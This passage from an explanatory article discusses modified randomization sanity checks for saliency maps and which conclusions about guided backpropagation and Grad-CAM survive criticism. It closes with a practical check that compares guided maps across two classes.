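*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two modified versions of the randomization test, which also appear in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The smooth version averages the results over several noisy copies of each picture, so that a method benefits less from random variation in its maps. The efficient version randomizes the whole network and, instead of measuring similarity, measures how much the map's complexity (roughly, how disordered its values are) increases. If a map was already noisy, its complexity can increase only a little.

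Hedström et al. report that both versions make the results more reliable. The efficient version may still miss the main problem with guided backpropagation, because it randomizes all the weights at once. Nie and colleagues found that a fully random VGG-16 reproduces every fine detail of the photograph, while a trained one leaves out much of the background. Randomization should therefore make the guided map more complex, so the method could pass the test even though its lines hardly depend on the class. Detecting this problem requires randomizing only the last layers, or keeping the weights and changing the class.

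The original test remains in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists both it and the version that averages over noisy inputs among the measures of whether an explanation reflects the model.

### Which conclusions survive

The criticisms of the randomization test cast more doubt on its passes than on its failures. Noise can lower a similarity score but can't raise it to nearly 1. Binder and colleagues explain why some similarity should remain after randomization, but not why a map should stay almost identical when the layer that separates the classes is random. Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues both changed the class in an intact network and found that guided backpropagation barely responded, so this evidence doesn't depend on random weights.

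The stronger claim that guided maps are independent of the model doesn't hold. The coding error made the maps look less sensitive to randomization than they are, and both the partly randomized VGG-16 and the paired pictures show that trained convolutions change the lines.

Passing the weight randomization test is only weak evidence of Grad-CAM's quality. At the last layer of a ResNet, the heatmap is almost certain to change when the weights are randomized, for the same reason as with CAMERAS.

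In Guided Grad-CAM, the highlighted region is therefore as trustworthy as the Grad-CAM map, while the lines show what the convolutions respond to within that region. A user can check a line by computing the guided backpropagation map for a second class, before multiplying it by the Grad-CAM map. If the stripes appear just as clearly for "boxer" as for "tiger cat", they aren't evidence for either class.
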